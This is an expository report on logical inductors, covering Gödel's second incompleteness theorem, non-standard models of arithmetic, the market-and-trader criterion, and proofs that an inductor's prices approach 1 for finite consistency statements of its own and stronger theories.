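# Logical inductors' trust in the consistency of their own and stronger theories

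## What did Gödel show, and what is a logical inductor?

A logical inductor is a computable process that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time. Each day it receives a few more theorems from a fixed axiom system and produces a new set of probabilities, including for sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the notion to describe uncertainty about questions that reasoning alone could settle. For example, someone who knows the definition of π may still not know its 87,653rd digit. Only more calculation will reveal the digit, and until then some betting odds on it are more sensible than others.

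Suppose that such a process receives the theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axiom system for the natural numbers. Most mathematicians believe PA is consistent, meaning free of contradiction. Kurt Gödel argued in 1931 that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. In that case, the sentence "PA is consistent" will never appear among the theorems, however long the process runs. Whether the process can still come to give that sentence a high probability depends on the difference between one general sentence and an infinite list of particular ones, which is easiest to see in Gödel's theorem.

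### Theories, proofs, consistency and soundness

A theory here is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything provable from them. A few of PA's axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. The rest are induction axioms, one for every formula φ(x) in the language of arithmetic: if φ holds of 0, and holds of x+1 whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these, but a simple program can decide whether a given string is one. The other main example is the set theory ZFC, which is strong enough for ordinary mathematics and proves translations of everything PA proves.

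A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule. A program can decide whether any finite string is a correct proof from the axioms of PA, and almost everything below depends on this.

A theory is consistent if there is no sentence A such that it proves both A and not-A. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language, including 0=1. A theory is therefore consistent exactly when it does not prove 0=1.

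Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. A theory is sound if all its theorems about the natural numbers are true. A sound theory is consistent, because 0=1 is false and so can't be one of its theorems. But a consistent theory can still prove a falsehood, as long as it doesn't also prove the negation of that falsehood. An example follows from Gödel's theorem in a few lines.

### The second incompleteness theorem

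Gödel first translated statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He assigned a number to each symbol and used these to build a code number for each formula and each proof. Since a program can check proofs in a theory T, the relation "x codes a proof in T of the formula with code y" is computable, and T can express it if T includes a modest amount of arithmetic. The consistency of T can then be written as the arithmetical sentence "no number codes a proof in T of 0=1", which is called Con(T).

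The second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory T does not prove Con(T) if a program can list its axioms and it contains enough arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the standard proofs need roughly primitive recursive arithmetic, a system much weaker than PA in which induction applies only to formulas without quantifiers. PA and ZFC are both more than strong enough.

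There is a further condition, on the formula that expresses provability. Write □A for the arithmetical sentence "T proves A". The usual proof requires the following:

- if T proves A, then T proves □A;
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- T proves □A → □□A.

The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives the full argument. The diagonal lemma, a general construction, yields a sentence G such that T proves "G if and only if not □G". Suppose that T proves G. Then T also proves □G by the first condition and not-□G by the equivalence, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G.

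This reasoning about T can be formalized within T. From the equivalence, T proves G → (□G → 0=1). By the first and second conditions, T then proves □G → (□□G → □(0=1)). The third condition gives □G → □□G, so T proves □G → □(0=1). The contrapositive is "if Con(T), then not □G". If T proved Con(T), it would therefore prove not-□G, and hence G. But a consistent T does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(T) either.

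Gödel's theorem depends on the conditions on □. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised an artificial substitute for provability, under which A counts as provable if some number codes a proof of A and no smaller number codes a proof of not-A. For a consistent theory, this definition picks out the same theorems as the ordinary one, yet a theory can prove its own "consistency" when the sentence uses Rosser's definition. Gödel's theorem concerns sentences that express consistency in the ordinary way, as Con(T) does.

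As the chapter explains, the theorem did more damage to David Hilbert's plan to prove strong theories consistent using weaker ones. If ZFC does not prove Con(ZFC), then PA, whose theorems are all theorems of ZFC, does not prove it either. The loss of self-proofs matters less, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so a proof of Con(PA) inside PA would have been poor evidence for it. Consistency can still be proved from stronger assumptions. ZFC proves Con(PA), and Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 with a form of induction that extends past the natural numbers into the infinite ordinals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the theorem limits derivations within a given formal system and leaves open whether some other conclusive argument shows the system to be consistent.

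### One general sentence and infinitely many particular ones

Con(PA) covers proofs of every length. For a particular k, the sentence "there is no proof of a contradiction from PA with k or fewer symbols" covers only proofs up to that length. Garrabrant and colleagues write this sentence as Con(PA)(k), and this report calls it a finite consistency statement. In this notation, Con(PA) is the single sentence "for every k, Con(PA)(k)".

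Each finite consistency statement can be settled by checking a finite number of strings. Suppose the language has twenty symbols and k is 10. There are then about ten trillion strings of length 10 or less. A program can test each one, and if PA is consistent, none will be a proof of 0=1. PA can verify the result of any computation that halts, so the record of this search converts into a proof, within PA, of Con(PA)(10). The same is true when k is a million, or a number too large to write out in decimal digits. The search takes far longer but is still finite, so a proof exists even if no one could ever print it.

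Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, proves the corresponding fact for a slightly different family of sentences, "the number n does not code a proof of 0=1", and shows that an arithmetic much weaker than PA suffices. Either family can be used here, because any k at least as large as the length of the proof with code n covers that proof.

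If PA is consistent, then for every k, PA proves Con(PA)(k), but by Gödel's theorem PA does not prove the single sentence "for every k, Con(PA)(k)". These facts are compatible because each Con(PA)(k) has a different proof, and a single proof, being finite, cannot combine infinitely many of them. A proof of the general sentence would have to work some other way, and PA has no such proof.

Grobner remarks that a theory's ability to prove every one of its own finite consistency statements is no mark of consistency, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including those statements. If the shortest contradiction in PA had a million symbols, the search at k = 1,000,000 would find it, and PA would both refute and prove Con(PA)(1,000,000). The proofs of the instances are therefore useful only to someone who already takes PA to be consistent.

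### Why PA does not rule out its own inconsistency

If PA is consistent, then so is the theory obtained by adding the negation of Con(PA), the claim that PA is inconsistent, to PA as an axiom. If this theory led to a contradiction, PA alone would prove Con(PA) by reductio, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

The promised theory, which is consistent but unsound, proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA. It also proves that 0 is not such a number, that 1 is not, and so on for every number. No contradiction results, because a derivation can use only finitely many of these denials, and finitely many denials cannot rule out every number. The theory also proves its own inconsistency, since any proof from the axioms of PA is also a proof from its axioms. In fact, both PA and this theory are consistent.

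Thinking about models makes this less baffling. A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. A model of PA is a collection of objects with operations that serve as successor, addition and multiplication. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, … form the standard model. Gödel also proved, in his completeness theorem, that every consistent theory of PA's logical type has a model. So there must be a model in which PA's axioms and "PA is inconsistent" are all true, and it cannot be the standard one.

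*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) gives the usual way to construct models of PA that differ from the standard one. It adds a new name c to the language and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, and so on to PA. Any finite set of these axioms is true of the ordinary numbers for a suitable choice of c. If the last one is c > 999, for example, c can be 1,000. By the compactness theorem, a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it has one, so PA has a model containing an object larger than every ordinary number. Logicians call such objects non-standard numbers. Because PA proves that every number except 0 has a predecessor, the model also contains c−1, c−2 and so on, all still larger than every ordinary number. It contains c+1 and 2c as well. There are as many different countable models of this kind as there are real numbers, according to *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic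 and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013).

In a model of PA where "PA is inconsistent" holds, some object d satisfies the formula "codes a proof of 0=1 from PA". For each ordinary number n, PA proves that n codes no such proof, and whatever PA proves is true in all its models. So d is non-standard, meaning that it is none of the ordinary numbers. Artemov calls it a "monster" proof. No finite string of symbols corresponds to it, so nobody could write it down or check it. Grobner proves more generally that any consistent theory T with a moderate amount of induction has a model in which "n does not code a contradiction" holds for every ordinary number n but Con(T) fails.

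PA cannot exclude non-standard numbers such as c. That would take a formula N(x) that is true of the ordinary numbers and nothing else. Such a formula would hold of 0, and of x+1 whenever it held of x, so by the induction axiom for N it would hold of everything in the model, including c. So no such formula exists, and the quantifier "for every k" ranges over whatever objects a given model contains. *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) starts its analysis from this fact. In PA, the general consistency statement rules out non-standard contradictions as well as real ones, while all the finite consistency statements together rule out only the real ones.

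If PA is sound, it does not prove its own inconsistency either, because that claim is false. Consistency alone would not guarantee this, since the theory just described is consistent yet proves its own inconsistency. So if PA is sound, Con(PA) is independent of PA, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute it.

### Prices in place of proofs

A reasoner limited to theorems can say nothing about an independent sentence, or about a provable sentence whose proof it has not yet found. It could assign probabilities to these sentences, but the standard rules of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A true statement about the 87,653rd digit of π follows from the rules of arithmetic, so it would have to be as probable as "1+1=2" from the start. Anyone who obeyed the standard rules would already know every mathematical consequence of their axioms. Yuan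 (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains the problem in terms of models. A reasoner that obeys the standard rules and gives every axiom of PA probability 1 can be uncertain about which model of PA is the true one, but not about the digits of π, which are the same in every model.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a market to relax the standard rules. The first component is a deductive process, a program that outputs a growing finite list of theorems of some base theory Γ. For PA, the list on day n could contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem appears eventually, though most appear very late.

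The second ingredient is a sequence of prices. On day n, each sentence φ has a price P_n(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1 that a program computes. This is the price in dollars of a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. In the literature on logical inductors, saying that an inductor "believes" φ means only that the price of φ is close to $1.

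A trader is a program that issues, for each day n, a set of orders to buy and sell shares at that day's prices. For example, a trader might buy three shares of φ at 40 cents and sell two shares of ψ at 30 cents, for a net outlay of 60 cents. A trader that sells a share it doesn't own owes $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues allow only efficient traders, which write out their orders for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

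The size of each trader's order must also vary continuously with the prices. This requirement is needed because of self-referential sentences like Gödel's G. Let χ be a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. Without the requirement, a trader could buy χ at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every price of 50 cents or more, so there would be no price at which trading stops. If orders vary continuously, a trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between. The requirement amounts to letting traders read prices only to finite precision.

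### When a trader exploits the market

Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Suppose also that the deductive process lists "1+1=2" as a theorem on day 10. Until then, nothing on the list rules out the possibility that the sentence is false and the shares are worthless. From day 10 on, every share is certainly worth $1.

| Day | Spent so far | Lowest possible net worth | Highest possible net worth |
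|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 100 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 1,000 | $500.00 | $500.00 | $500.00 |

The trader never stands to lose more than $4.50, and its winnings grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market.

In the exact definition, an assignment of true or false to every sentence is plausible on day n if it respects the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem listed by day n true. A trader's holdings have a net worth under each plausible assignment. The trader exploits the market if the set of these net worths, over all days and all assignments plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

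The definition values shares using plausible assignments, whether or not the shares ever pay out, so it also constrains the prices of sentences that Γ never decides. Suppose "PA is consistent" and its negation both trade at 40 cents. If PA is sound, it proves neither. But exactly one of them is true in every plausible assignment, so a trader can buy one share of each every day for 80 cents, hold a pair worth exactly $1, and gain 20 cents a day without risk. An unexploitable market therefore cannot keep these prices forever.

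The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the prices. Any computable sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor over Γ. Yuan describes the criterion as a weak version of the "no Dutch book" conditions that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used to justify the ordinary laws of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money for whoever accepts it. The original conditions forbid every Dutch book. Only a logically omniscient reasoner could meet them, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem the reasoner doesn't can construct a Dutch book. The logical induction criterion applies only to efficient bookmakers and lets them win a limited amount.

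Because the criterion tolerates bounded profits, it guarantees nothing about any particular day, only about what happens as the days go on, and every result about logical inductors has to be read that way. If the price of "1+1=2" stayed at 50 cents for a thousand days and then rose to $1, the profit of the trader in the table would stop at about $500, which would not violate the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are set to zero.

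For every deductive process, there is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. There is therefore a computable logical inductor over every theory whose axioms a program can list, including PA and ZFC. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by constructing an algorithm that computes such prices. They describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting and ultimately impractical. It is relevant to the question of consistency because of what the criterion implies.

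### Where the prices settle

The first implication is that prices converge. For every sentence φ, the price P_n(φ) approaches a fixed value as n grows, the limiting probability P_∞(φ). Suppose that it did not, and that the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and climbing back above 60. A trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, for a gain of at least 20 cents on every round trip and with never more than 40 cents at stake. Infinitely many round trips bring unbounded profit, which the criterion forbids. (The actual proof replaces this abrupt trader with one that responds continuously.)

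The limiting values also fit together as probabilities should. If Γ proves φ, then P_∞(φ) is 1. If the price settled at 90 cents instead, a trader could wait until the deductive process had listed φ and then buy a share each day, for a sure gain of about 10 cents each. Similarly, P_∞(φ) is 0 if Γ refutes φ. If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the limiting probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the limiting probabilities of φ and ψ. Suppose that φ and ψ settled at 30 cents each and "φ or ψ" at 70. A trader could sell a share of "φ or ψ" and buy a share each of φ and ψ, making 10 cents, because the payouts cancel whichever sentence, if either, is true.

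These properties are enough to make P_∞ a probability distribution, by a theorem that Haim Gaifman published in 1964. The shorter paper *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a distribution over the consistent completions of Γ. A completion is a consistent way of settling every sentence that Γ leaves open. For each model of PA, the set of all sentences true in that model is a completion. The limiting probability of φ is the chance that a completion drawn at random from P_∞ contains φ.

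With PA as the base theory, every completion contains Con(PA)(k) for every ordinary number k, because PA proves each of these sentences. Their limiting probabilities are therefore all exactly 1. Some completions also contain the general statement Con(PA), while others, which belong to models with a non-standard proof of a contradiction, contain its negation. Coherence alone does not determine how the probability is divided between Con(PA) and its negation.

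The limit also does not determine how soon the price of a finite consistency statement Con(PA)(k) rises. A program could reach the same limit of $1 for every theorem by pricing each sentence at $0 until the deductive process listed it, and at $1 from then on. Such a program would have to wait for the proof, and the proof of Con(PA)(k) by exhaustive search may be longer than any computer could store. A logical inductor does better because it satisfies provability induction, which means that if the sentences in a sequence of theorems are quick to write down, the price of the nth one on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

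## Why does a logical inductor come to trust its own theory?

The finite consistency statements of a consistent theory are theorems, and provability induction applies to them. The result is a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call belief in finitistic consistency. Let Γ be a consistent theory that, like PA, contains enough arithmetic to verify the result of any computation that halts. Let f be any computable function from the positive whole numbers to themselves. Then for every logical inductor over Γ,

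P_n(Con(Γ)("f(n)")) → 1 as n → ∞.

The sentence for day n is "there is no proof of a contradiction from Γ with f(n) or fewer symbols", and its price on day n approaches $1 as n grows.

The function f determines how long a proof each day's sentence covers. With f(n) = n, the sentence for day 1,000 covers proofs of up to 1,000 symbols. With f(n) = 10^n, it covers proofs of up to 10^1,000 symbols. The theorem holds for both functions, and also for f(n) = Ackermann(n,n), an example from slides that Garrabrant and colleagues prepared in August 2016. The Ackermann function grows far faster than any exponential. In the usual version, Ackermann(3,3) is 61, while Ackermann(4,4) has too many digits to write out.

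If f is constant, the theorem adds nothing to what convergence already guarantees. For example, if f(n) is always 1,000,000, the sentence is the same every day, and its price approaches $1 because Γ proves it. But if f grows, there is a new sentence each day, and the inductor has only until that day to price it well.

### Each statement is provable and quick to write

The proof of the theorem has four steps. The first is to show that every sentence in the sequence is true. Γ is consistent, so it has no proof of a contradiction, and in particular none with f(n) or fewer symbols.

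Second, Γ proves every sentence in the sequence by the same exhaustive search that settles any finite consistency statement. Here the search must first compute f(n), which takes finite time because f is computable.

The third step is that the sentences are quick to write, because each contains a definition of f and the number n, but not the value f(n). The quotation marks around f(n) in the formula indicate this. In full, the sentence reads: "for every v, if v is the output of f on input n, then there is no proof of a contradiction from Γ with v or fewer symbols". Suppose f(n) is 10 raised to the power 10^n. On day 20 the decimal expansion of f(n) has more than a hundred quintillion digits, but the definition of f fits on one line. Only the numeral for n changes from one day to the next, and on day 1,000,000 it has seven digits. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the distinction between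 the definition and the value matters when f is very slow to compute. The sentence is quick to write even if computing f(n) would take longer than the age of the universe.

So the sentences Con(Γ)("f(1)"), Con(Γ)("f(2)"), and so on are an efficiently computable sequence of theorems. The fourth step is to apply provability induction to this sequence, which gives the result. Only the first step is specific to consistency. The argument relies mostly on provability induction, which is proved by constructing a trader and calculating its gains and losses.

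### The trader behind provability induction

Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … be an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, and suppose that the price of φ_n on day n does not approach $1. Then, for some ε > 0, the price is below 1−ε dollars on infinitely many days. For example, if ε = 0.1, a share of that day's theorem costs less than 90 cents on infinitely many days.

A trader can take advantage of this as follows. It waits for a day when φ_n costs less than 90 cents and buys one share. It then buys nothing more until the theorems on the deductive process's list settle that φ_n is true. That day must come, because φ_n is a theorem, and from then on the share is worth $1 in every plausible assignment. The trader then waits for the next day with a price below 90 cents and does the same again. Its first four purchases might go like this:

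| Purchase | Day bought | Price | Day of proof | Lowest possible net worth before the proof | Net worth after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $0.80 | 10 | −$0.80 | $0.20 |
| 2 | 12 | $0.85 | 900 | −$0.65 | $0.35 |
| 3 | 1,000 | $0.70 | 2,000,000 | −$0.35 | $0.65 |
| 4 | 2,000,005 | $0.89 | 3,000,000,000 | −$0.24 | $0.76 |

Each completed purchase earns at least 10 cents. The trader never holds more than one unproved share, for which it paid less than 90 cents, so its net worth never falls below −$0.90. If the price were low on infinitely many days, the trader would never run out of purchases, and its profit would have no upper limit. It would then exploit the market, but no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor. The price of φ_n on day n can therefore be below 90 cents on only finitely many days.

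With ε = 0.01, a thousand purchases earn at least $10 instead of $100, but the profit is still unlimited, so the price can be below 99 cents on only finitely many days. The same reasoning works for every margin, however small, so the price approaches $1.

The dates in the table make no difference to the argument, because the definition of exploitation sets no deadline and does not discount later profits. The trader waits almost two million days for its third proof and almost three billion for its fourth, and it may miss any number of bargains in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose this trader because it makes the proof easy, and that a cleverer one would exploit the low prices faster. Their proof is simple, but it gives no date by which the inductor must have learned the pattern.

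### Making the trader efficient and continuous

The trader in the table breaks two of the rules for traders. It must check whether the deductive process has settled φ_n, which may take longer than an efficient trader is allowed. It also jumps from buying nothing at 90 cents to buying a full share at 89, although orders must vary continuously with prices. The full proof by Garrabrant and colleagues fixes both problems.

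To stay efficient, the trader limits its checking time. On day n it counts a sentence as proved only if it can confirm the proof in n steps or fewer, using the list from that day or an earlier one. If the check takes 5,000,000 steps, the trader won't have the result before day 5,000,000. Its information may be badly out of date, but it never counts an unproved sentence as proved, and it eventually registers every proof.

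The trader buys fractions of shares so that its orders vary continuously with the price. For ε = 0.1, it buys as much as its limit allows at 90 cents or less and nothing at 95 cents or more. Between those prices the amount falls linearly, so at 92.5 cents it buys half its limit. The limit on any day is one share minus the shares it already holds in sentences that haven't been proved.

Each full share now costs less than 95 cents, so it earns at least 5 cents once it is proved. Suppose the trader has bought S shares in total so far. They cost at most 0.95 × S dollars. All but one share's worth have been proved, so together they are worth at least S − 1 dollars. The trader's net worth is therefore at least 0.05 × S − 1 dollars, which is never below −$1 and grows without limit if S does.

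It remains to show that S grows without bound. If it did not, all purchases after some day would total less than half a share. Every share bought before that day would eventually be proved, leaving room under the limit for more than half a share. The trader would fill that room on the next day with a price below 90 cents, buying more than half a share, which is a contradiction.

The opposite trade works for sentences that Γ refutes. Take any efficiently computable sequence of such sentences. If the price of the nth one on day n is above 10 cents infinitely often, a trader can sell a share on such a day, wait for the refutation, and keep the money. The price of the nth sentence on day n therefore approaches zero.

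So far the argument has considered the price of each sentence on one day only, which leaves open whether Con(Γ)("f(100)") could have a high price on day 100 and a low one a week later. A further theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, called persistence of knowledge, rules this out in the long run. For a sequence of theorems like this one, the lowest price that φ_n has on day n or any later day also approaches $1 as n grows. This is because a trader can watch all of the first n sentences on day n, instead of only the nth, and buy whichever has become cheap.

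### How the pattern gets into the prices

The trader is a short program that buys certain shares when their price is low, without requiring evidence that the corresponding sentences are theorems. It belongs to the infinite list of efficient traders whether or not there is reason to expect it to do well. That list also includes traders that sell every finite consistency statement and traders that buy sentences at random. The logical induction criterion requires only that none of them exploit the market. If Γ is consistent, some traders could exploit the market by betting on consistency unless prices adjusted to prevent it, so the prices must adjust.

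Each day, the algorithm in *Logical Induction* combines a growing number of traders into one, with a budget that limits how much each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader's orders on day n can gain at most 1/2^n dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. If the combined trader would buy many shares of φ_n at any price below $1, the price must be very close to $1 to keep the possible gain within this limit. Traders that buy finite consistency statements profit when the statements are proved, while traders that keep selling them lose money with each proof and gradually exhaust their budgets.

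Yuan says the criterion corresponds loosely to an ability to notice patterns in mathematical statements before being able to prove anything about them. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas, often without proof, and Hardy checked them rigorously. Once enough of them had turned out to be correct, Hardy had reason to trust a new formula before checking it, even if its proof would be far longer than any he could produce. The sequence φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … corresponds to Ramanujan, the deductive process to the slow checking, and the prices to Hardy's opinions.

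The analogy with Hardy fits finite consistency statements well in that the early ones do get proved, and each proof confirms a bet that some traders have made. It fits less well in that Hardy judged a person whose other work he knew, whereas the guarantee for the inductor depends only on all the sentences being theorems. If the sequence contained one false sentence among the first million and none afterwards, the prices would still approach $1, because a trader could leave that one out.

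### Why this does not contradict Gödel's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof in Γ of the general sentence "for every k, Con(Γ)(k)". Belief in finitistic consistency concerns only individual sentences, one for each day, and Γ proves every one of them. The inductor gives these sentences high prices before the deductive process reaches their proofs.

The same situation arises with ordinary programs. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a very slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although Γ cannot prove that it always does. For each particular n, Γ does prove "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2", because the program's run on n can be written out as a proof. These sentences are quick to write, so the inductor's price on day n for the nth one approaches $1 as n grows, possibly long before the program finishes running on that input. This does not violate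 the limits on proof, and the case of consistency has the same form.

A logical inductor can also give a sentence a high price without having a proof of it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as an answer to a question that arises for agents that act only on proofs. For these agents, it explains, the required statement either has a proof within the allotted budget or does not. Prices allow degrees of confidence between those two cases. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), which studies how to estimate mathematical quantities from arguments that fall short of proof, describes a logical inductor's reasoning as inductive rather than deductive, because it gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far. Gödel's theorem limits what can be deduced from the axioms of Γ, but a program can still assign 99% to a sentence that Γ will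 prove later, or even to one that Γ will never prove.

The argument for the finite statements does not work for the general statement, "Γ is consistent." Suppose this sentence trades at 50 cents forever. The trader buys a share and waits for a proof, but no proof ever comes, so it never buys again and never makes a profit. If it ignored its limit and bought a share every day, its lowest possible net worth would fall by 50 cents a day without end, because on every day some plausible assignment makes the sentence false and all the shares worthless. The trader does not exploit the market either way, but this does not determine what price the sentence actually receives.

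The inductor also never gives a high price to all the finite consistency statements on the same day. For each function f, there is a day after which the price of each day's sentence stays above 99 cents, but that day may be different for each f. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues gives a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences on any one day, so on every day infinitely many finite consistency statements have a price of zero, even though each eventually gets a high price.

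A stronger kind of trust would conflict with Gödel's theorem. In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues consider a theory that proves "if I prove φ, then φ is true" for every sentence φ. When φ is 0=1, the theory proves "if I prove 0=1, then 0=1". Since it also proves that 0 is not 1, it can conclude that it does not prove 0=1. It has then proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Trust in the finite consistency statements is weaker and does not require inferring φ from "Γ proves φ".

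### Programs that never halt

Garrabrant and colleagues raise the objection that their theorem concerns only computations that search for a contradiction in PA, not the consistency of PA itself. They reply that this is "precisely correct". Con(PA)("f(n)") is a prediction about what a finite search will find, and the theorem is one case of a more general result about programs that never halt.

Let q_1, q_2, q_3, … be an efficiently computable sequence of programs and y_1, y_2, y_3, … an efficiently computable sequence of inputs, such that q_n never halts on input y_n. Let f be any computable function. Then

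P_n("q_n halts on input y_n within f(n) steps") → 0 as n → ∞.

The proof is similar to the previous one. Running q_n for f(n) steps takes finite time and shows that the program hasn't halted, so Γ refutes each sentence. Each sentence is quick to write because it contains the program's text and the definition of f, but not the result of running either. The conclusion then follows from the half of provability induction that deals with refutable sentences.

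The theorem on consistency follows from the theorem on halting. Let q be a program that tests strings in order of length and halts if it finds a proof of 0=1 from Γ. If Γ is consistent, q never halts. In the earlier example of a twenty-symbol language, if testing each string takes at most a thousand steps, a proof of 0=1 with ten or fewer symbols would make q halt within about ten quadrillion steps. In general, there is a computable function g such that any proof of 0=1 with f(n) or fewer symbols would make q halt within g(n) steps. By the theorem on halting, the price of the claim that q halts within g(n) steps goes to zero. A logical inductor's prices also come to respect implications that Γ proves along a sequence like this, so the price of the claim that there is a proof of 0=1 with f(n) or fewer symbols goes to zero too. The shorter paper by Garrabrant and colleagues presents trust in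 finitary consistency as a consequence of the theorem on halting in this way.

The wider theorem allows a different program every day. Suppose someone invents a new way to search for contradictions in PA each day, and a fast program can write out the code for each method. One method might test strings at random, while another might start from axioms that look suspicious. If PA is consistent, every method fails, and the inductor's price for "today's method finds a contradiction within f(n) steps" approaches zero. The theorem also covers searches for things other than contradictions. For example, if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then a program that looks for an exception never halts, and the same conclusion applies to it.

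The time limit in the theorem is essential. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Without a limit, "q halts" is a claim about infinitely many steps, and if q searches for a contradiction in Γ, then Γ cannot refute that claim. So the price of "q halts" does not go to zero, although the price of "q halts within f(n) steps" does for every computable f. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the inductor puts such programs in the "don't hold your breath" category.

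Some programs that do halt belong in that category too. If each q_n halts, but only after more than f(n) steps, then "q_n halts within f(n) steps" is still false and just as easy to refute as if the program ran forever, and its price also approaches zero. But when every program in an efficiently computable sequence halts, Γ proves each sentence "q_n halts", with no time limit, because it can verify the completed run, and provability induction sends the price of the nth sentence on day n to $1. The inductor can thus come to expect that q_n will halt, but not within f(n) steps.

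Garrabrant and colleagues consider a second objection, that the halting problem and trust in Γ are both difficult because of self-reference, not prediction. Gödel's sentence G refers to its own provability, and Turing's proof uses a program that halts if and only if another program predicts that it won't. Both constructions are designed to defeat whatever tries to judge them, whereas a search for contradictions in Γ takes the same steps and finds the same strings whatever price the inductor puts on its success. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that learning to trust Γ is therefore different from learning to trust oneself, and they prove separate theorems about a logical inductor's beliefs about its own prices.

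## Does it trust stronger theories and distrust inconsistent ones?

A search for contradictions in ZFC handles finite strings in the same way as a search for contradictions in PA, and PA can verify the result of either. The theorem on finite consistency statements therefore extends beyond the base theory. Let Γ be the base theory and f any computable function, as before, and let Γ′ be any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for every logical inductor over Γ,

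P_n(Con(Γ′)("f(n)")) → 1 as n → ∞.

For example, if ZFC is consistent and an inductor receives only theorems of PA, its price on day n for "ZFC has no contradiction with 10^n or fewer symbols" still approaches $1.

The proof follows the one for Γ itself. Each sentence is true because Γ′ is consistent, and it can be proved in Γ by a finite search. The sentences are also quick to write, since only the program that lists the axioms has changed. By provability induction, the inductor's probability for the nth sentence on day n therefore approaches 1 as n grows.

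The search has to recognize axioms, but if a program only lists them, running it may never settle that a given string is not an axiom. William Craig published a remedy in 1953. It replaces the mth axiom on the list, A, with "A and A and … and A", where A appears m times. The new axioms prove the same theorems as the old ones. To test a string, a program counts the repetitions and generates the original list only up to that number. PA and ZFC do not need the remedy, since simple programs already recognize their axioms.

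### Why the strength of the theory makes no difference

The proof works regardless of what the axioms of Γ′ are about and whether Γ′ is weaker than, stronger than or incompatible with Γ. The two theories can even use different languages. For example, ZFC's axioms use a symbol for set membership that PA lacks, but the proof only requires PA to represent those axioms as strings with code numbers.

If ZFC is consistent, PA proves neither Con(ZFC) nor the weaker statement "if PA is consistent, then ZFC is consistent". If PA proved the weaker statement, ZFC would too, because ZFC proves everything PA proves. ZFC also proves Con(PA), so it would then prove Con(ZFC), and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. Adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom is therefore not enough to prove Con(ZFC).

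The gap disappears when each consistency sentence covers only proofs up to a given length. If ZFC is consistent, PA proves Con(ZFC)(k) for every k by the same kind of search that proves Con(PA)(k). An inductor over PA therefore comes to trust ZFC in the same way it comes to trust PA.

A logical inductor also comes to trust theories that contradict each other. The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the possible sizes of infinite sets of real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that if ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent after adding either the continuum hypothesis or its negation. So if ZFC is consistent, the prices of the finite consistency statements for both extended theories approach $1, although the added axioms cannot both be true. These prices are predictions about whether a search will find a contradiction, so they also approach $1 for a consistent theory that proves falsehoods.

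### A different theory each day

Garrabrant and colleagues state the theorem for one fixed theory, but the proof still works if the theory changes from day to day. Let Γ′_1, Γ′_2, Γ′_3, … be an efficiently computable sequence of consistent theories. This means that a fast program can write out, for each n, a program that lists the axioms of Γ′_n. Then

P_n(Con(Γ′_n)("f(n)")) → 1 as n → ∞.

Each sentence is still quick to write, because a fast program writes out the program for Γ′_n. The result also follows from the theorem on programs that never halt if we let q_n be a program that searches Γ′_n for contradictions.

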